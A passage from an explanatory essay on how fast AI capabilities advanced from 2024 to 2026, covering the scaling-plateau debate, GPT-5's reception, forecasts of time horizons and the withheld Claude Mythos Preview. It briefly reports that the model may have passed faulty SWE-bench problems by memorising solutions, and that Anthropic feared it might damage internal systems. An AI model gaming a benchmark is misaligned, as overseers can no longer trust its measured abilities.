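How far the method could go was much harder to see. OpenAI published a graph showing that o1 scored higher on a mathematics test the longer it thought, but left the numbers off the horizontal axis. Outside researchers tried to reconstruct the graph and found that it probably stopped at around 2,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). When they asked o1 to think for longer, it did not. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on o1, had said in October that 20 seconds of thought helped a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and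 training it 100,000 times longer, but customers could not test whether anything similar was true of o1.

Narayanan and colleagues had also studied a related method, in which a model attempts a problem again and again until a checker accepts an answer. A simple calculation shows why this can stop helping. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability $p$, and that the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability

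$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If $p$ is 10% and $f$ is 5%, that comes to 69%, and more attempts won't raise it. In many of the realistic coding settings the researchers tested, performance peaked after about ten attempts and then fell. o1 didn't work this way, but reinforcement learning also depends on reliable grading.

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, on December 20. According to *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025), o3 scored about 72% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, where the best score a year earlier had been 4.4%. François Chollet, who co-created the ARC-AGI benchmark and was known as a scaling sceptic, called the model a "genuine breakthrough". But OpenAI did not make the full model generally available until April 2025, so for almost four months most people could read about o3's scores but could not try it on their own work.

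### Three interpretations

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had been warning of a wall since March 2022, when Nautilus published his article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that, like Moore's law in computer chips, they are observed trends that might not continue. Research on models larger than GPT-3 had already found that scaling was faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

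In April 2024 Marcus added data in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and found huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then a small one to GPT-4 Turbo 13 months later. He acknowledged that saturation might explain the slowdown, so he also looked at the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections, where models were still far from the ceiling, and found the same pattern. By then several companies had caught up with GPT-4, but none had clearly passed it.

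When the Orion story broke, Marcus treated it as vindication in *CONFIRMED*. He had some grounds for this, since he had made his prediction publicly, well in advance and without inside information, and people who had used an unreleased model were now describing something like it. He also had an answer to o1. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that every company was demonstrating its reasoning models on mathematics and coding because it could generate large amounts of verified data in those fields. He did not expect the method to work as well on open-ended everyday problems, and he pointed out that reasoning models still made things up.

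Marcus's public data could not test scaling because, as far as outsiders could tell, no lab had released a model much larger than GPT-4. Anthropic had twice updated its medium-sized model but not its largest, and Google had done much the same. If GPT-4 Turbo was no bigger than GPT-4, one would expect a flat line between them. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, but he could not see how OpenAI had trained it. Only the labs had results from larger training runs, so the leaks mattered a great deal to his case.

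Garrison Lovely, a journalist, had also expected a disappointing new generation of models and had said so in June 2024. By January he had changed his mind, arguing in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (Lovely, 2025) that AI was improving quickly at things most people never ask it to do. Chatbots still could not count the letters in "strawberry", but in September 2024 o1 had outscored human experts on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, on which the best model had barely beaten chance in mid-2023. In a METR study of machine-learning tasks, AI agents beat experts when both had two hours. The median expert won over longer periods, though the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts at eight hours.

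Lovely described a growing gap between what insiders saw and what the public heard, but nearly all his evidence was public. In December 2024, a reader could have learned most of it from benchmark results, but not from the main newspapers alone. He found that many mainstream sites had not mentioned o3 and that several had run headlines about a slowdown the day after its announcement. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology later disowned a student's paper on AI-assisted materials research that he had cited as evidence, and TIME removed the reference from his essay.

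Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor disagreed with both the optimists and the pessimists in an essay that Willison (2024) recommended on December 19, the day before OpenAI announced o3. They accepted that labs had trained larger models and held them back, but thought a run might have failed for technical reasons, a model might have been too underwhelming to release, or a lab might still have been trying to improve it. They thought that labs had already used most of the readily available text by the time of GPT-4, and that further scaling would need new ideas, such as training on video. Nobody had shown that labs had tried many such ideas and failed, which would be necessary to conclude that scaling was finished.

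Narayanan and colleagues also argued that people should stop deferring to insiders' forecasts. So many companies were close to the frontier, some of them publishing their methods, that secret results put an insider at most a few months ahead, which they thought mattered little in a three-year forecast. In their view, universities had as much technical expertise as the labs. They added that insiders had money at stake, and noted that Sutskever had promoted scaling while OpenAI was raising funds but became critical of it once he ran a company with less capital. They suspected that o1 had made it easier for labs to admit to trouble with scaling, because the labs could now say they were switching to something better.

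The essay's point about incentives is strong, but the "sudden about-face" it describes was less of a reversal than it looked, because Altman and Amodei had not publicly given up on scaling. The gloomier claims came from unnamed staff, a founder who had left OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who had complained on a podcast that extra chips were no longer producing more intelligence. The essay also says that very little new information lay behind the change of mood, but the leaks were new, and they were probably the best information outsiders had yet received about a pretraining run larger than GPT-4's.

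### GPT-4.5 and the later evidence

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Many people found it disappointing, and according to Transformer, a publication about AI, its reception seemed to support the reports of a stall. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself had thought the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the nickname for an update to Anthropic's medium-sized model. The unnamed sources had therefore been right about the size of the improvement and the weakness in coding, and one had correctly told Bloomberg not to expect a release before early 2025. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

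The claim that pretraining had plateaued held up less well. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining losses of the models OpenAI had built since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen slowly from 2022 through 2025 and about seven times faster since early 2026. Sutskever's description loosely fits the slow years, but the speed-up shows that pretraining had not reached a permanent limit in 2024. Raschka, who had said throughout 2025 that pretraining was merely boring, took the data as confirmation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

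Raschka also wanted to see the losses plotted against computing power instead of dates. Without that plot, outsiders still can't tell whether Orion matched the curve OpenAI had forecast. They can't check Anthropic's denial either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released in December 2026, shows Anthropic's own losses also falling over time, but a falling loss can still be higher than a scaling law predicted.

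Marcus was wrong when he told TIME in November 2024 that "now it seems like we are stuck". The best ECI score kept rising, and it rose faster once reasoning models arrived. His narrower claim, that labs would need more than larger pretraining runs, has held up better, since much of the progress in 2025 came from RL and longer reasoning. His suspicion that the new method would work best in mathematics and coding has also held up better, since the measured acceleration is concentrated there.

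Lovely was right that progress was continuing and perhaps speeding up. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor were right that it was too early to declare scaling over, and their estimate of the insiders' lead was about right for this case. OpenAI's staff had used Orion by the autumn of 2024, the press reported their verdict in November, and customers could test the model in February. But the insiders did know more than everyone else about the narrow question of how Orion had turned out, and outside expertise could not have replaced what they had seen.

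## GPT-5 and the plateau verdict of August 2025

OpenAI saved the name GPT-5 for a model after Orion. Many people had expected GPT-5 in 2024, about a year after GPT-4, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article in Puck. Instead they got smaller releases, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3. By the summer of 2025, Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were claiming that their companies were close to superintelligence, which made the expectations for GPT-5 even harder to meet.

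### The release and its reception

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, calling it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). Altman told reporters it was "the best model in the world" (Data Phoenix). GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, only about three points more than OpenAI had announced for o3 the previous December. Its factual accuracy improved more. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error when it reasoned before answering.

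Users began complaining on Reddit within hours of GPT-5's release. A popular technology YouTuber found GPT-5 better than an older model at programming a chess game with Pokémon as pieces, but worse than GPT-4o at making a birthday invitation. On August 11, Michael Rovatsos, an AI scholar at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in The Conversation (2025) that the release might mark the end of ever more complicated models. In *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins wrote for Futurism that "the tech really isn't getting better".

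The New Yorker published the most careful version of this view on August 12, in Newport's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He compared pretraining to building a car and the later stages of training to souping it up. He argued that labs had turned to the later stages because bigger pretraining runs had stopped bringing worthwhile gains, and that "no amount of tweaking" would turn a Camry into a Ferrari. He accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code and more natural prose, but the gains felt narrow to him, like a software update, whereas anyone could tell that GPT-4 had leaped ahead.

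Newport also cited a paper by Apple researchers, who found that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity. But they had tested models older than GPT-5, and no one can infer how fast the limit on what models can do is moving from where it stands at one moment.

The critics he interviewed spoke mostly about usefulness and money. Gary Marcus, who called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", said he did not hear many companies say that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models. Ed Zitron, a technology analyst, predicted "a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market", and Marcus thought it might reach a hundred billion. The linguist Emily Bender expected the effects to depend on how many managers fell for the hype. These views were not direct evidence about the pace of research, since a company can sell less than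 it hoped while its models improve quickly. Marcus still thought that new techniques could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, as early as the 2030s.

### What the public measures showed

GPT-5 was an ordinary step forward on public measures. METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best, xAI's Grok 4, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. METR's summer progress report (2025) suggested that AI's ability to work autonomously on software might recently have grown even faster than the long-term trend.

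Epoch AI's data showed large gains over the preceding year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 49% in August 2024 and Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025. Epoch also compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using tests prominent at the time of each, and found dramatic improvements in both.

In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford explained the mismatch between these figures and the mood by saying that people had already been shocked by o1 and o3, especially when OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024. Anyone who had followed those models had seen most of the improvement before GPT-5 came out.

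The figures showed that AI had not stopped improving, but they could not rule out a slowdown that had begun that summer, because even a halving of the pace takes most of a year to show up in the ECI.

### Why Greenblatt lengthened his forecast

On August 20, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was therefore about 50% faster than its long-run rate. Yet he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

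He did so because he had thought a much bigger speed-up was plausible, in which labs scaled up RL so successfully that the 50% horizon reached eight hours by August. GPT-5 was 1.8 doublings short of that, or about eight months at the 2025 pace. Labs had greatly expanded RL, and several had trained models much larger than GPT-4, but he saw no very large jump.

Greenblatt also suspected that the faster pace of 2025 came from a single bump when o3 was released. METR's figures are consistent with this. Between o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, the horizon grew from 92 to 137 minutes, a doubling time of about 200 days, which is close to the old rate.

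The rest of his argument depends on how far there was still to go. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of about 25 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 400 times as long, and

$$\log_2 400 \approx 8.6 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 8.6 \times 170 \text{ days} \approx 4 \text{ years}$$

where 170 days is the doubling time he expected from then on. To reach one-month tasks by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a chance of about 25%. Even then, he thought, automating all research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps three to eighteen months on top. Very little room was left before 2029.

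Greenblatt took the 2025 data as evidence that fast progress would last longer and that AI had not neared its ceiling soon after GPT-4. When a reader suggested he was reading too much into one product, he replied that he had changed his view mostly because of what happened in the rest of the year.

### The model that outsiders could not try

On July 19, less than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to Gizmodo, it worked under the students' time limits of four and a half hours per session, without tools or internet access. Google also reported a gold-level result. The public could use neither model, and the public models that researchers tested on the same problems scored at most 13 points, below the 19 needed for bronze.

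OpenAI's researchers said the model was a general-purpose language model that relied on new RL methods, and that they had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. Jerry Tworek, one of the researchers, said the same RL system had helped to train ChatGPT Agent, which was already on sale. But when OpenAI announced the result, The Decoder (2025) noted that nobody had independently confirmed it and that the method was unclear.

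The result surprised people inside and outside the company. The Decoder reported that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2025 below 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at OpenAI he had thought gold in 2025 was really unlikely. The ideas had started coming together only about six months before the interview, and the final push took a couple of months. So until that spring, an OpenAI employee could have been as wrong as the markets.

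Altman himself told the public about the gap in July, when he said that GPT-5 was coming soon, that the Olympiad model was a separate experiment, and that OpenAI did not plan to release that level of ability "for many months". A reader of Greenblatt's post quoted this statement and worried that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. Newport's article did not mention the Olympiad, although it appeared more than three weeks after the announcement.

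Epoch AI thought the result was less of a leap than it looked, because public models already had much of the necessary skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given four attempts, had solved one of the moderately hard problems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) provided stronger evidence. Its procedure had a public model write a solution, improve it, and then repeatedly list and correct its errors, and accepted a proof only if it passed five checks in a row. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the procedure solved five of the six problems. Without it, GPT-5 scored 38.1%, even when it could pick the best of 32 attempts. GPT-5 came out after the contest and might have seen the problems in training, but the other two models could not have.

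Huang and Yang had first posted their result, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in July 2025, within days of OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders could therefore match the score almost at once with a public model and some extra programming. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained for the purpose, which also solved five of the six. Using RL on proofs is difficult because a computer can check a final number far more easily than an argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, got round this by training one model to grade proofs as experts had graded them, and another to check that the errors the first one reported were real. A third learned to write proofs that got good grades. On the hardest problems the system kept rewriting a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 checks.

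The insiders' lead on this ability, counted from OpenAI's announcement, was between a few days and about four months, depending on whether a public model with extra programming around it counts as a match. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores on that year's Olympiad problems, according to AFP (2026). The ability also got much cheaper. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports a gold-level score from a small public model for 12 cents.

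### Why a product is a weak test

Before GPT-5, each new number in OpenAI's GPT series had meant a far larger model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the usual increase at roughly a hundredfold. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had concentrated on the stages after pretraining. People who treated GPT-5 as the next test of scale were therefore judging a model that had not been scaled up in that way. Newport told NPR that GPT-5 was not the transformative technology people "had been promised ever since GPT-4", as Georgetown University reported, and measured against that promise, his criticism was fair.

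Companies can also use research gains to cut costs. OpenAI said GPT-5 outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer tokens. At the same price per token, an answer would cost between a fifth and a half as much. That saving matters a great deal to a company serving hundreds of millions of people, though it hardly matters to someone looking for a smarter chatbot.

Many users did not know which model they were judging, because ChatGPT now had a router that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned first. The fast model replaced GPT-4o and the slower one replaced o3, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, complained that "GPT-5" sometimes meant the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst (post shared by Willison, 2025). On one independent ranking, GPT-5 came first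 when set to high reasoning effort but fell below the older GPT-4.1 when set to minimal.

Frequent releases also make progress hard to notice. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. At 14 ECI points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points, which is less than the uncertainty in many single scores. GPT-5 scored about 24 points more than the original GPT-4, released 29 months earlier. Someone who went straight from one to the other would have noticed the difference, but regular users got it in small steps.

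An invented example shows how little a disappointing release should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's research has stalled. If it has, a disappointing flagship product is 90% likely. If it hasn't, cost-cutting, routing and high expectations still make one 60% likely. The likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true, is then 90/60, or 1.5:

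$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 1.5 = 0.375, \qquad \frac{0.375}{1.375} \approx 27\%$$

The observer should go from 20% to 27%, which is some way short of a verdict.

### The following year

A plateau still looked possible for a few months. In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. Compared with GPT-5 alone, that would mean a doubling time of about 14 months. But the plausible range ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR judged the improvement to be on trend. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

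In December OpenAI released GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported that the model matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of tasks in GDPval, the company's test of office work in 44 occupations, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. This was the kind of broad, practical improvement that Newport had found missing, although the tasks were well specified and OpenAI ran the test. A month later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in Epoch AI's testing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The previous best was 19%.

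In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. At the pace Greenblatt expected, the best model would have reached just under five hours by then, slightly below the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6. He had once thought models might reach eight hours by August 2025, and they probably did so six months late. He was right that GPT-5 was not a big jump, but he underestimated the progress that followed.

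Staff at the labs still had better tools than the public. Scientific American reported that in a test on research-level mathematics that month, the companies' internal efforts ended up "vastly outperforming their public models".

The critics' verdict on GPT-5 as a product has held up better than their verdict on the field. GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, and people with everyday questions had little reason to be impressed. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* observes that most ordinary language tasks had become too easy for users to notice further gains. Newport's claim that tweaking could not replace better pretraining is harder to judge. Models improved a lot in the six months after his article, but OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in early 2026, so the later gains do not show how far tweaking alone could have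 taken the labs.

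## The capability jump of Claude Mythos Preview, seen first inside Anthropic

OpenAI published only one result for its Olympiad model. In April 2026, Anthropic published more than 200 pages about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the date staff began using it, so outsiders can work out how far behind the company they were.

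### From internal use to public access

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage internal systems, so it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely, which the company had never done before. Staff got an early version on February 24. Outsiders still had good reason to think that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was Anthropic's best model, and the company's latest Risk Report discussed nothing more capable.

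On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic did not release the model to anyone else, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since staff began using the model |
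|---|---|---|
| Staff begin using an early version | February 24 | – |
| METR tests an early version | March | 1 to 5 weeks |
| Anthropic announces the model and partners get access | April 7 | 6 weeks |
| The public GPT-5.5 matches it on some tests | By early May | About 10 weeks at most |
| METR publishes its time horizon | May 8 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | June 9 | 15 weeks |

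Anthropic's other public models did not close the gap in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company conceded Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos Preview when it released the model on April 16. Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.8, released on May 28, did not advance beyond Mythos Preview either. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model on general sale, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

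Even then, customers had it for only three days. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company responded by disabling the model for every customer, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Access returned on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, 18 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

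The length of the lag also depends on the ability. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the simulated attack on a company network set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and that it slightly outscored Mythos Preview on isolated expert-level tasks. But Fable 5 routes questions about cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, which scored 16.6% on one set of end-to-end hacking tasks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. For that kind of work, Fable 5 did not give the public what partners had received in April.

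### What the tests measured

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That was about as high as its tasks could measure, and METR labels the result as being for an early version of the model. The interval fits inside Opus 4.6's, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, ordinary progress would have raised it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 17 in the two months before the announcement, while six months' worth of progress would have raised it to 34. METR's result is compatible with either figure, so the best-known outside measure does not show whether there was a jump.

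Anthropic's evidence for a jump came from the AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index. The company combined scores from about 300 models, most of them in Epoch's public data, on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted one straight line to its own best models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of three recent models was the breakpoint.

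Simple arithmetic explains most of that range. Suppose a model lands $e$ points above a trend that rises $s$ points a year, and the breakpoint is $t$ years earlier. The ratio of the slopes is then roughly

$$R = 1 + \frac{e}{s\,t}$$

In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which is a lead of about five months. The formula gives a ratio of 3.6 if we count from Opus 4.6, two months earlier, and 2.1 if we count from Opus 4.5, about four and a half months earlier. The jump is the same size in both cases, so the lead in months is a better guide to its size than the ratio.

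That lead was uncertain too. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's score precisely, and Anthropic worried most that a different, equally reasonable choice of benchmarks would have produced a different result.

Individual tests of AI research gave mixed results. One measures how much a model can speed up a program that trains a language model. Opus 4.5 made it 17 times faster, Opus 4.6 made it 34 times faster, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster, which was proportionally a smaller step than the one before. The jump was obvious on a reinforcement-learning task involving a four-legged robot, where the three models scored 19.5, 21.0 and 30.9. An outside tester also used an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights. Opus 4.6 had found two of them, and Mythos Preview rediscovered four, which the tester estimated would take an experienced engineer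 several days to a week.

### Was the jump real, and would it last?

Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to back up in public, because the details would reveal its research. Outside reviewers got more of those details than readers did.

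In the early weeks, several Anthropic staff members claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Public debate that spring was about whether the jump would continue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four possible causes: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that make each further gain easier, and AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. He thought the first two most plausible but could not rule any out. He doubted the last because he estimated that AI was speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times, far too little to explain what looked like six months of progress in two.

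The evidence for a large training run was indirect. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. A lab that makes one unusually large jump in size gets future progress early, but cannot keep increasing size at that rate. Opus 4.7 fitted this explanation, since it came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only one point above the old trend. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could make use of its extra size.

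That is a reasonable inference, though Opus 4.7 may also have been built without whatever Anthropic's researchers had discovered. Outsiders did not know how much computing power went into either model, and in December Anthropic disclosed that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

Other critics suspected that the jump was large only on the tests Anthropic chose. *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an outside analysis from early May, put the model five to seven months ahead of trend on the AECI. But it also estimated a score on the public ECI, using Epoch's code and the published results, and there the lead was only one month, with a range from one month behind to almost four ahead. Changing a few benchmarks raised the lead to two months. Part of the difference may be that the AECI trend includes only Anthropic's models. Todd noted that the company had been behind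 on the public index, so Mythos Preview may just have caught up with its rivals.

The same analysis gives a good reason to distrust one of the most impressive scores. Mythos Preview got 93.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. In February, OpenAI had audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that 82 of them (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of them, perhaps because it had memorised their solutions. Anthropic said memorisation was not the main cause of the improvement.

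In cybersecurity, the evidence for a real jump grew stronger over time. The May analysis pooled several hacking tests and found the model less than a month ahead of trend, slightly behind GPT-5.5. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

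The two analyses disagreed partly because they sometimes covered different versions of the model. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that partners received on April 7 was much stronger. In early May no model had completed the harder of AISI's two simulated attacks, but the April version later did so in three of ten attempts. The May analysis had also relied heavily on the CyberGym benchmark, which Epoch AI considered essentially saturated, and newer, harder tests clearly separated the two models. Insiders could compare the versions all along, while some outsiders did not know there were two.

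In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster pace by a wide margin, but according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. Results from later models would be needed to tell which.

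Todd expected that if the jump was as large as the AECI implied, METR would find an 80% time horizon of about six hours. METR found 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. That fell short of Todd's figure, but his figure was probably too high. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, and at METR's recent pace, going from one hour to six (2.6 doublings) would take about ten months. Going from one hour to three (1.6 doublings) would take roughly six months. Mythos Preview did that in two months, so it was ahead of trend on this measure, though with large uncertainty.

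The next model did not bring a second jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, says that their AI research abilities were on the expected trend line and that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. In June, the public evidence therefore leaned towards a one-time jump. A later estimate that includes Anthropic's unreleased models points instead to a trend almost twice as fast as before.

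### How a withheld model distorts the public record

A constant delay between internal use and release does little harm to a trend line. At the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI measured, a 15-week delay puts the public record about four points behind the lab, but both lines have the same slope. The trouble starts when the delay changes. If internal progress is steady at $g$ points a year and $d(t)$ is the delay behind whatever the public can use at time $t$, the public record rises at

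$$g\,\big(1 - d'(t)\big)$$

where $d'(t)$ is the rate at which the delay is growing. When the delay grows by one month every two months, public progress appears to run at half its true speed. When the lab releases nothing, the delay grows by a month every month and progress appears to stop. It then appears to leap as soon as the lab releases its latest model.

A hypothetical lab shows how misleading this can be. Its models improve by 14 points a year, and it finishes a better one every three months. It normally releases each model a month after finishing it, but it withholds two in a row.

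| Month | Lab's best model | Public's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 103.5 | 100 |
| 7 | 107 | 100 |
| 10 | 110.5 | 110.5 |

In month 9, an outsider would have seen no progress for eight months and might reasonably announce a plateau. Between months 7 and 10, the public record rises by 10.5 points, a rate of 42 points a year, and the same outsider might announce that AI progress has tripled its pace, although nothing inside the lab changed at any time.

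Anthropic's public record that spring was less misleading than this, because the company kept releasing other models and published Mythos Preview's scores after six weeks. But announcing a model without releasing it distorts a chart in the other direction. Analysts usually date a model by its general release. Mythos Preview had none, so they used its announcement date, April 7, and compared a model that few people could use with rivals that anyone could buy. Dating that level of ability from the release of Fable 5, nine weeks later, would erase the one or two months by which Mythos Preview seemed to beat the public ECI trend and cut its five-month lead on the AECI to three.

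Outside evaluators do not fully correct for any of this. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable, and each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. After its May update, the chart had a figure for Mythos Preview but none for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which customers were already using.

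### Will labs keep research models to themselves?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what it could do to other people's software, but a lab might also withhold a model because of how it could help the lab's own research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, posted the following March. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

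Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competition, arguing in 12 interviews that selling such a model would help rivals catch up. In ten interviews, researchers said that labs have limited computing power and might gain more from using it for their own research than for serving customers. One said that \$100,000 of computing power might do work worth \$1 million in researchers' salaries. Security came up in six interviews, including the risk that competitors would copy a released model's abilities by training on its answers.

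The most common argument for release, made in ten interviews, was that labs need revenue and investors. A start-up founder said people overestimate the chances of secrecy because "holding a model back is expensive" for a company that must raise another \$20 billion every year. Others thought outside customers would find valuable uses that a lab lacks the expertise to find, or that secrets would leak anyway as staff changed jobs. In seven interviews, researchers suggested that governments might stop labs from keeping such models to themselves.

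These counts are more useful for describing the arguments than for predicting what labs will do. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited took part, and seven of those 25 worked at a frontier lab at the time. An AI model also sorted the answers into categories.

The events of 2026 don't fully fit either camp's view. Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview for security reasons, which the researchers had raised less often than competition or computing power. Nine weeks later it began selling a model of the same class, as those who stressed revenue would have expected. The government did intervene, but it took a model away from the public instead of forcing one out of a lab. Several interviewees had suggested that labs might sell weaker versions of their best models, and Fable 5 came with a restriction roughly like that. When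 its filters detect work on building frontier language models, such as designing a pretraining system, they pass the request to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be worse.

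## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders could not tell whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, because the answer depended on models Anthropic had not released. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and the company let them see how those models had scored. On November 5, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the public version.

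### What METR could see

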